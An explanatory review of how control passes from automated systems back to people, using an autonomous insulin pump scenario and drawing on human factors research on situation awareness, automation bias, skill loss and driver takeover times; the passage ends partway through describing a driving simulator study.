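# Handing control from automated systems to human operators: human factors principles and their use in AI medical devices

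## What it means to hand control back to a person

Handover of control is the transfer of responsibility for a task, and of the means to carry it out, from an automated system to a person. An airline pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects, a driver when a partly self-driving car reaches a stretch of road its software cannot handle, and a nurse when a machine that doses a drug can no longer keep the patient stable. In each case the system has reached a performance boundary, the edge of the conditions in which it can do its task safely. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another, have written extensively about such transfers, much of it about driving and aviation. It is less clear how much of this research applies to medicine, because a patient's condition changes at a different pace from traffic, and several people on a hospital ward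 might take over, whereas a car has one driver.

### An insulin pump that runs out of options

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes who is in intensive care with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) following pneumonia. To keep blood sugar within a range, the patient receives insulin into a vein from an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug at a controlled rate. Barcodes identify the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe. If they match, the pump programs itself, selects limits for the infusion rate and starts without final confirmation from anyone. A sampling device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously, and the pump changes the insulin rate in response. Within the limits, the pump also learns how much insulin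 the patient needs and adjusts the rate before blood sugar drifts.

Then the blood sugar stops responding well enough. The pump's software predicts that it will not bring the level back under control, so it posts an alert on the electronic health record, sounds an alarm and issues a takeover request, which is a signal for a person to take control. The nurse can look up the reason for the alert, the pump's dosing history and its projection of what comes next, and acts on this information. The handover goes smoothly, but Sujan and colleagues wrote the scenario to illustrate good design.

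*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same patient's care as it runs today. The nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump, reviews the blood sugar results and changes the rate when the clinical protocol calls for it. Because the nurse never gives up control, handover becomes a problem only when automation is introduced.

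The case comes from Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM), a collaboration between the consultancy Human Reliability Associates, the health service body NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The project was motivated by medication errors. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million a year in England, with more than 700 deaths. According to the University of York's project page, the team studied the clinical system as a whole rather than the technology itself. One of its six closing recommendations was that developers should design for handover between clinicians and autonomous systems.

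For the 2020 analysis, the team first broke the present infusion process down into its goals and tasks (a hierarchical task analysis). They then used SHERPA, a standard method of error analysis, to identify how a person could get each task wrong. Finally, they mapped how the process would run with the autonomous pump in place. A consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part, and the team interviewed ten further clinicians about the likely effects. The learning pump existed only as a description, and no nurse took over from one, even in simulation. The paper is therefore good evidence of the difficulties that experienced people can foresee, but it provides no evidence of how often handovers fail or how long they take.

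### Four questions and a proposal

Sujan and colleagues divide the handover problem into four questions: when to hand over, whom to hand over to, what to hand over, and how. The pump could alert clinicians only once it has failed to control the blood sugar, or much sooner, so that they can prepare. The alert could go to the nurse at the bedside or to a doctor elsewhere in the building. It could report only that there is a problem, or also include the pump's past actions and a forecast of how the patient's condition will change. It could arrive as an audible alarm or a text message.

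Decisions about who receives the message, when it is sent and what it contains depend on one another. A doctor two floors away needs the message earlier than a nurse standing by the bed, and probably needs more of the history. Designers who set the timing before choosing the recipient would get the timing wrong.

Clinicians interviewed in 2019 for a 2022 paper by Sujan and colleagues found it hard to say when an automated system should hand control back. A hospital educator imagined a plan to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, under a regime that allows up to four. The pump has reached four, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25 (several times a healthy level, in British units). The educator asked whether the pump should go to six, eight or twelve, and at what point it should report that "there's something really not happening right here". *Human factors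 challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) describes this choice as a tradeoff between accuracy and timeliness. A pump that alarms after 15 minutes will sometimes call a nurse to a patient whose insulin was about to work. If it waits an hour, fewer of its alarms will be unnecessary, but the patients who do need help will be sicker when the nurse takes over.

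The 2020 paper proposes a graceful handover, which gives the person enough time, information and continuing machine support to take over safely. Its trigger points should reflect both human performance and the specific clinical scenario. A fixed alarm threshold fires at the same reading whether the nurse is beside the pump or busy with another patient, and whether the patient can tolerate high blood sugar for an hour or, as may happen in sepsis, needs tighter control than usual. Under the proposal, the pump would have to allow for the time a person needs to regain control. Driving researchers measure this time in seconds, but nobody measured it for the pump.

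Sujan and colleagues say only that the pump would "ideally" work this way, and they give no formula or number of minutes for the trigger point. The proposal also assumes that the pump can recognise the limits of its own performance and foresee situations beyond them. The same paper gives an example in which this assumption fails. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time it fails to detect that the patient needs tighter control, and carries on. It issues no takeover request, so better timing could not help, and safety depends on a clinician noticing the discrepancy unprompted.

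### The loop that the person takes over

The scenario's pump is a closed-loop device, a medical device that measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment in response. A sensor measures the variable, here blood sugar. A control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a change in treatment, which an actuator, here the pumping mechanism, delivers. The sensor then measures the body's response, and the cycle repeats. The smart pumps that hospitals already use do not necessarily close this loop. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2021), a report from HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, explains that their smart functions are meant to prevent serious overdoses and underdoses. A pump can check a programmed dose for such errors without measuring what the drug does to the patient.

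In September 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The guidance gives manufacturers non-binding recommendations on design, testing and the evidence they submit before sale, and covers devices such as insulin systems, ventilators and automatic anaesthesia machines. It contains no specific recommendations on machine learning, the feature that distinguishes the scenario's pump. The FDA expects manufacturers who use machine learning to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

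A person may have to take over control for two reasons. The first is a fault, such as a failed sensor or lost contact between the parts. The device may then stop its automatic operation and enter a fallback mode that its designers have prepared for that event. The second is that the treatment fails even though every part works as designed. In the scenario, the sensor reads correctly and the insulin flows, but the patient's body does not respond. Sujan and colleagues count both as possible triggers for handover. The second is much harder to detect, because a broken sensor can produce a missing or impossible signal, while a patient who is resistant to insulin looks for some time just like one who is slow to respond.

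### Levels of automation

The amount of control to hand back depends on how much the machine was doing. Engineers describe this with levels of automation. The best-known scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, ranks cars from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), and Sujan and colleagues built a matching scale for infusion pumps. Today's smart pumps are at level 2 and can automatically check details such as the identity of the drug and the patient. A level 5 pump starts from a clinical guideline and modifies it based on what it learns about the patient's response. Between these levels, the nurse's job changes from using the pump to supervising it. A nurse using a level 2 pump needs to know how to load and program it, while one supervising a level 5 pump needs to know its safe limits and how to tell when it is about to exceed them.

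The scale borrowed from driving fits a little awkwardly, because a fully automated car needs no standby driver, while the level 5 pump still alerts a nurse when it has a problem. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) uses drug dosing to illustrate a scale that suits handover better because it sorts systems by what the human is doing.

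| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Give standard care | Human |
| 1 | Recommends a dose | Decide whether to look at the advice and follow it | Human |
| 2 | Changes the dose | Check continually | Human |
| 3 | Changes the dose and alerts people when highly uncertain | Stand by as backup, without watching continuously | AI |
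| 4 | Changes the dose | Provide no backup | AI |

The scenario's pump belongs at level 3 on this scale. Handover is most vulnerable at this level because it is the only one where the system depends on a person who is not watching. At level 2, someone is already watching and can step in at any moment, as when an anaesthetist oversees the experimental systems for controlling sedation during surgery that Festor and colleagues place at this level. At level 4, nobody is available to receive control. Festor and colleagues accept that people may react late at level 3, provided that the delay stays within what the application allows, but they also require the system to detect states in which its own output may be wrong.

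Their last column records both who decides and who bears the burden of responsibility, and at level 3 it lists the AI. If that is right, a nurse who answers the alarm receives responsibility along with control, just when the patient is doing badly.

### What kind of transfer it is

Hospital staff already use the word "handover" for one clinician passing a patient to another, at the end of a shift or when an ambulance crew arrives. The two often follow a fixed order of topics such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Sujan and colleagues asked in 2019 whether handover between an AI system and a clinician should have an equivalent. Two differences matter for the answer. In a handover between clinicians, the person receiving the patient can question and disagree, and the two work out together what needs doing. An alarm allows none of this unless designers build it in.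 What is handed over also differs. The nurse who takes over from the pump may have been looking after the patient all day, and need only take on the dosing and learn how it has gone so far.

*A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* classifies transfers of control by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards, which gives four types. All four could occur with the pump. The nurse can start the infusion, which gives control to the pump. The pump can ask the nurse to take over. The nurse can override the pump without being asked, because the dosing looks wrong. Or the pump can resume by itself after an interruption, which may surprise a nurse who believed it was off. Research on takeover requests concerns the second type, but the septic patient whose pump carried on regardless depends on the third, the nurse's own override. Sujan and colleagues raise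 the same point in their 2019 paper when they ask whether to wait for the pump's alarm at all, or to make sure that clinicians can recognise for themselves that they will need to retake control.

A person can also take over monitoring while the system keeps control. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* treats transfers of monitoring and control as separate transitions. In one of the 2020 examples, the pump's software assigns 70% confidence to the patient needing a different insulin scale and 30% to staying on the present one. The pump changes the scale and shows the clinician an "uncertainty marker". It continues dosing, but the clinician should now monitor it. A design could use this as an intermediate stage, so that a later takeover request reaches someone who has already looked at the situation.

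Transfers may also be planned or unplanned. A car that drives itself only on motorways has to return control at every exit, and the driver can see the exit coming. In hospitals, a planned transfer may happen when an operation ends or a patient leaves the ward for a scan. Staff can prepare by agreeing on who takes over and choosing a quiet moment. The failing insulin infusion is unplanned, though it need not be sudden, and the pump's forecast is valuable because it can give staff some of the time to prepare that they would have in a planned transfer.

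### What the person has to know

However a person takes over control, they need situation awareness. The commonly used definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the bedside, perception means noticing that the blood sugar is 25 and that the pump is already giving four millilitres an hour. Understanding means knowing why the insulin is not working, such as whether the infection has made the body resistant or the line has come out of the vein. Anticipation means judging where the blood sugar will be in an hour and what a larger dose would do by then.

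An alarm alone provides only part of the first level of situation awareness. In the scenario, the nurse can also open a history and a projection, which are meant to add more. These compete with many other demands on the nurse's attention, since a patient in intensive care can have six to twelve infusions running at once. Automation also tends to reduce situation awareness before any alarm sounds. FDA defines this effect as a reduction in the user's awareness of the patient or the technology when a device takes over clinical decisions and carries them out.

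Sujan and colleagues point out that an autonomous insulin pump cannot detect a treatment that nobody has documented. Suppose a doctor gives a steroid, which raises blood sugar, and has not yet recorded it. The pump's data then show only that the patient is resistant to insulin. Its alert can correctly report that the dosing has stopped working, but its projection may still be wrong because the pump does not measure the cause. The nurse who takes over has to find that cause by asking the doctor.

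## What happens to people while automation is in control

A nurse who had set the insulin rate by hand all morning would probably have asked about a steroid hours earlier, after repeatedly raising the rate and seeing that it didn't work. A nurse who takes over from the pump doesn't have that history in mind. Human factors researchers call a person "out of the loop" when they have stopped following a process because a machine is running it. Such people can lose situation awareness, watch the process less closely, accept the machine's output without checking it, and forget how to do the job by hand. These problems have different causes, so a measure that fixes one may not fix the others.

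### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why overseeing an automated plant can be harder than operating it manually. The paper is mostly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over if it goes wrong.

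Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators also have difficulty checking the system's decisions. If a computer is used because it can weigh more data more quickly than a person, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

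Taking over is harder still, because the operator has to do it when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

The paper reasons from earlier studies and plant practice rather than reporting an experiment, but it has aged well. Strauch (2017), writing after a career at the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems remained despite decades of research and many accident investigations. The argument needs some adjustment for hospitals, because Bainbridge describes a bored operator, whereas a nurse looking after a dozen infusions has too much to watch.

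### Lost situation awareness

Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and decisions about what the process would do next, which are more useful than a list of readings. Someone who takes over suddenly, as the crew of Air France 447 did when their autopilot disconnected in 2009, has to act on very little information until they have time to check and think.

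Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested the effect by having students do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control the students kept. Then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and students who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. If so, telling staff to pay attention would not fix the problem, because a person can attentively watch every decision the machine makes and still understand the situation less well than if they had made the decisions themselves.

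In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) looked for a division of labour that avoids the problem. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. They worked at ten levels of automation, which divided monitoring, devising options, choosing one and carrying it out differently between student and computer. In some trials the automation handed back full manual control three times, at random moments, for a minute each. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was going on. During normal operation, students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped to carry out actions but left the strategy to them. They did worse when they devised strategies jointly with the computer.

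In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also with 30 participants, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people recovered less well when the automation stopped if it had been carrying out the task for them. The same division of labour had helped most in normal running.

### Complacency

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that a person trusts too much. It differs from a lapse of vigilance, in which a person tries to keep watch but cannot sustain it. Kaber and Endsley associate complacency with highly reliable automation, which gives people good reason to trust it. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the result a conundrum: the more reliable and robust an autonomous system is, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when they have to.

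Some complacency is sensible. A nurse with ten pumps to watch makes good use of their attention by checking the most dependable one least often, and this fails only when that pump is the one with the problem. Continuing to trust a machine after it has visibly failed is harder to defend. *Lessons Lost* (2021), a review of the subject from the US research organisation MITRE, mentions pilots who kept using automation the whole time it was failing.

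### Automation bias

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of what a machine reports or recommends. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no prompt appeared. Unlike complacency, it can occur when the person is fully engaged and looking at the display.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which the engine display showed a false fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down in response, although researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study that the magazine cites, 25% of pilots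 with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with an electronic one.

Uncritical acceptance of a machine's output matters at handover because the machine that gives up control also provides the explanation of what went wrong. If the insulin pump's message lists insulin resistance as the cause of high blood sugar, a nurse may accept that and raise the dose when the line has actually come out of the vein. A more detailed message should improve situation awareness, but it also gives the nurse more to accept uncritically.

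### Loss of skill

Bainbridge separates the skill of controlling a process from the knowledge needed to diagnose it. An experienced operator can bring the process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Without practice, operators first lose their sense of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator may then be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own overcorrection. At the bedside, a nurse could similarly overcorrect by raising the insulin again before the last increase has acted, sending the patient's blood sugar too low.

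Diagnostic knowledge fades too, since people retrieve most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and still drew on that experience, but their successors would have none. This has already happened on a small scale at a hospital in Hong Kong, which taught its junior doctors only the computerised record system. For *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) had to train anaesthetists there to write a patient's record by hand.

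Some recent evidence suggests that clinical skill itself can also decline. In a 2025 observational study at four Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other explanations, such as a change in patients or workload. If the fall does reflect lost skill, experienced doctors lost it within months, even though the software only gave advice and left them more practice than a closed-loop device would.

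### How much worse a higher degree of automation makes it

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the view that people do better with more automation while it works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of a stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The autonomous insulin pump performs all four.

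Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, counting outcomes as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
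|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The figures also measure only how consistently the outcomes rise or fall with automation, not by how much, so nobody can use them to estimate how many more errors a nurse would make. Results varied considerably between experiments. For situation awareness, the figure was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, while four others showed no relation and two showed a relation in the opposite direction.

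The most useful result for designers concerns the difference between automation that only analyses information and automation that also chooses the action. In experiments that varied automation across that step, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. This figure comes from at most six experiments, which is reason for caution, but it agrees with Endsley and Kiris's idea that making the choice keeps a person informed. A system that displays a forecast and leaves the dose to the nurse would therefore be safer than one that also chooses the dose.

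Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that hardly any of this evidence comes from people doing their own jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and those four showed little of the trade-off. In the one with air traffic controllers, every correlation was zero. In their own later study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed operators used computerised procedures at different degrees of automation in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Performance after failures did not get worse as automation increased, and situation awareness, as they measured it, improved.

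Wickens and colleagues replied that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The study tested awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, when it should have tested whether they knew the current readings. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. The most serious objection is that the automation never failed. The computerised procedures kept working when a valve in the plant failed.

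That last objection is right about the lumberjack effect, but it makes the nuclear study more relevant to medicine. When a patient stops responding to insulin, the pump may still be working properly and able to supply the dosing history and a forecast. The nurse is then in a position somewhat like that of the nuclear crews, whose support system kept working while the plant malfunctioned. When a sensor breaks and the pump drops into a fallback mode, the student experiments are the closer match. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question how far the effect extends to complex workplaces, which is reasonable because the evidence on both sides is thin.

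### How a closed-loop device can hide deterioration

A closed-loop device can keep even an attentive and skilful person from noticing a problem, because its job is to correct the changes that would have raised concern. Bainbridge noticed this in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting each change until the trend is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know about the loss until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

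The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a device holds a patient's blood pressure at 66 with a drug that raises it by 3 for each unit of dose, up to a maximum of ten units. The patient starts to bleed internally, and the pressure they would have without the drug falls by 6 every ten minutes. The monitor's alarm sounds at 60. (These numbers are invented, and no real patient responds so evenly.)

| Minutes | Pressure without the drug | Dose | Pressure on the monitor |
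|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 66 |
| 10 | 54 | 4 | 66 |
| 20 | 48 | 6 | 66 |
| 30 | 42 | 8 | 66 |
| 40 | 36 | 10 (maximum) | 66 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 60, alarm |

With the dose fixed at two units, the alarm would have sounded after ten minutes, with most of the drug's dose range still unused. With the closed loop, it sounds after 50 minutes. By then the patient has bled for 40 minutes longer, the dose is at its maximum, and the pressure is already falling. For most of that time, the device controlled the pressure as its designers intended.

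The information was available in the dose all along. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system also monitor the variables it adjusts for unusual changes. In this example, an alarm set at five units would have sounded after 15 minutes, but doses also rise for harmless reasons, and staff would have to respond to those alarms too. Bainbridge also argued that machines should fail obviously, and warned against "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually. A graceful handover is different, but a device that tapers its support while a nurse takes over could create the same difficulty unless it clearly shows how much it is still doing.

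### What a trial with anaesthetists found

Anaesthetists have argued about how automation affects attention since the 1980s, when hospitals began to consider computers that copy vital signs into the patient's record. One worry was that doctors who no longer had to read and write down the numbers would stop noticing them. Tse and colleagues tested this in a randomised simulation at Tuen Mun Hospital in Hong Kong, where ten anaesthetists used an automated record and ten kept the record by hand. Each took over a patient partway through a below-knee amputation and managed the case for 45 minutes. The scenario included pain from the tourniquet, its release, and bleeding.

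The researchers measured vigilance by whether the anaesthetists noticed six sounds from the suction tube, which can mean blood loss. They measured situation awareness by telephoning the anaesthetists with nine questions, such as the most likely cause of the patient's low blood pressure. Both groups noticed 56.7% of the sounds and had a median score of 88.9% on the questions. The automated group rated their workload at 34.2 out of 100, compared with 46.7 in the other group. They also spent 26% of their coded time entering data, compared with about 34%, and produced more complete records.

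Tse and colleagues conclude that the automated record reduces workload without compromising vigilance, but the trial is too small to support the claim about vigilance. With ten people in each group and wide variation between individuals' scores, the result is compatible with a true difference of about 30 percentage points in either direction. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem for situation awareness, for which they calculated a 13% chance of detecting a difference. The handwriting group was also using an unfamiliar method, which may have distracted them and hidden an advantage of working by hand.

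Even so, the result counts against the idea that any manual task keeps people in the loop. Bainbridge had remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing them, and anaesthetists who charted by hand missed more than two in five of the suction sounds. Two simulator and operating-room studies from the 1990s, cited by Tse and colleagues, likewise found no loss of vigilance when a computer or an assistant kept the records. These findings provide little evidence about closed-loop devices, though, because the computer took over only the writing. The anaesthetist still made every treatment decision, and the meta-analysis found a smaller risk with automation that leaves decisions to people.

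### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The idea follows from her argument about skill and would also refresh situation awareness, but she did not test it in the paper. The closest evidence is about people and automation sharing the work continuously. Kaber and Endsley's results favour keeping people involved, although the best arrangement for normal running was not the best for recovery. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation that brings the benefits without any of the risk.

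Manual periods in a hospital, unlike those in a simulator, can make a patient's care worse. If the pump controls blood sugar better than a nurse does, the patient's blood sugar will be less well controlled while the nurse practices. Wards could reduce this risk by choosing stable patients and quiet hours, but that practice teaches little about unstable patients, whose care nurses will have to take over. Nurses who still run ordinary infusions for other patients may need fewer manual periods.

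Training with simulated failures avoids the risk to patients. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator was enough to teach how a process behaves, while fast reactions needed a realistic one. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training has to teach general ways of investigating a problem. The case of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine suggests that a reminder to cross-check is not enough, and that trainees may need to experience a wrong message and its consequences. None of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed participants to automation failures during training. Some of the difficulty it found may therefore be the shock of a first failure, which such training could reduce. Adding artificial failures to a device in real use is a bad idea, because staff would stop trusting it. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable automation may need the largest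 training budget, because its operators get no practice in their daily work.

Displays can show what the machine is doing and why. Slides from NASA on human-automation interaction state that this transparency supports situation awareness and so reduces the problems that follow a failure. The meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one. Bainbridge doubted that operators would look at a display of a system that almost never fails, and suspected that people learn less from information that takes no effort to absorb. The case for displays is strongest for masked deterioration, where the operator is missing a fact that a display could show. If a trend line of the dose appeared next to the blood pressure, a nurse who looked at it on an ordinary round at minute 20 would see that the patient needs three times as much drug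 as before.

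## How long people take to regain control

A nurse who first sees that trend line when the alarm sounds has to catch up on half an hour of dosing while the patient gets worse. Driving researchers have studied this kind of catching up in detail, usually by measuring takeover time, the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. In experiments it averages less than three seconds. That average understates how long the slowest drivers take, and it leaves out the time drivers still need after the first input to get the car fully under control.

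### The steps of a takeover

A driver and a nurse go through much the same steps, but some of them are far longer for the nurse.

| Step | Driver | Nurse answering the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears a tone | Hears an alarm, perhaps from another room |
| Leave the other task | Puts down a tablet | Makes another patient safe to leave |
| Reach the controls | Moves hands and feet | Walks to the bed |
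| Rebuild understanding | Looks at the road and mirrors | Reads the dosing history, checks the patient and the line |
| Decide | Brake or change lane | Raise the dose, replace the line or call a doctor |
| Act | Presses the brake or turns the wheel | Changes the treatment |
| Stabilise | Returns to a steady course | Watches until blood sugar is back in range |

The steps overlap, so their separate times cannot simply be added together. For example, a driver can look at the road while reaching for the wheel. Takeover time covers everything up to the driver's first action. It does not include stabilising, which can take much longer. Some drivers may need up to 40 seconds before their control of the car is completely steady.

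Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The international standard ends takeover time at the start of manual driving. Some researchers take this to mean the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, take it to mean the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

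One reason not to treat hands on the wheel as a sign that drivers have regained control is that they take about the same time to get physically ready in different takeover scenarios. Drivers need longer to understand a busy road than an empty one, so a time that is the same for both cannot be a measure of understanding. Reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex. In simulators, drivers typically touch it within two seconds, before they have decided what to do.

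On a ward, the nearest equivalent is silencing the alarm, which a nurse can do within seconds of arriving without knowing why the insulin isn't working. The first change of dose is a better sign that the nurse has taken control, but a nurse may read the history, examine the patient and rightly decide to leave the dose alone. A log that counts only control inputs would miss this takeover, so a hospital would also have to count recorded decisions to leave the dose unchanged.

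### Why the average misleads

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies provided 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown. Both groups did what the experimenters asked, so much of this nearly thirtyfold range comes from differences between the tasks.

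Individual times are skewed as well. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. Suppose eight drivers out of ten take 2 seconds, one takes 4 and one takes 10. Their mean is 3 seconds. A car that allowed 3 seconds would give eight of them enough time, but leave one driver a second short and another seven seconds short. The slowest driver is the most likely to crash, and a designer who knew only the mean would not know that anyone took that long.

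Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, which is the time from the takeover request to the moment the system can no longer handle the situation. They found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow drivers down on average also tend to make their times vary more. The published means are probably somewhat too low, because they leave out drivers who never responded.

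Most of these experiments require drivers to take over urgently to avoid an obstacle. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied transfers without urgency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers gave control to an automated car and took it back when prompted, either while monitoring the system or while reading a newspaper. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Times were longer and varied more when drivers were reading. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reports that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver is doing.

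A driver who took 25 seconds might have been able to take over sooner, since nothing was in the way and there was no reason to hurry. But a designer cannot assume that the same driver would have been quick in an emergency, which is why the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) urged designers to consider the range of times and not only the average.

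### What makes people slower or faster

Many experiments varied one condition and kept the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences between such pairs of conditions. Results marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
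| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Takeover request given, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | −1.41 seconds |

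Drivers who have longer to take over use the extra time to check the mirrors, adjust their seat and look around, so the longer times in the first row don't mean that they are worse at taking over. Takeover time depends partly on how fast people can respond and partly on how fast they think they need to. A time measured in an emergency may therefore be too short for a safe takeover, and one measured without time pressure may be longer than necessary.

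The clearest effect of secondary tasks is physical, because moving the arms from a device to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the takeover request. The evidence on mental load is less consistent. Liang and colleagues conclude in their review that mentally demanding tasks in particular tend to lengthen takeover time, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect after accounting for other conditions. In one experiment in the review, a phone conversation changed average takeover times by less than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster while talking.

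Traffic had a larger effect in the same experiment. Younger drivers who were not on the phone took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. This fits the idea that they had to find a gap before they could decide what to do.

Findings on the effect of age are mixed. The phone experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. In another experiment, where drivers were reading in light traffic with little urgency, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, although some of the experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

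The advantage of sound over a purely visual signal also varies, averaging 1.41 seconds in the comparisons above but only about 0.2 seconds in an experiment with drivers who were watching a video or talking on the phone. A likely explanation is that drivers respond to a visual signal almost as fast as to a tone when they are looking at it, but may miss it for several seconds when they are looking elsewhere. If so, the benefit of sound depends on how often people would otherwise miss the signal.

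### Fast takeovers and good ones

The quickest takeovers are often poor. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The participants were told that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and they worked on a visually demanding task on a screen. Then the car in front swerved away and revealed an accident in their lane, while a tone and an icon told them to take over. Half had five seconds to respond and half had seven. A second group of 17 drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone.

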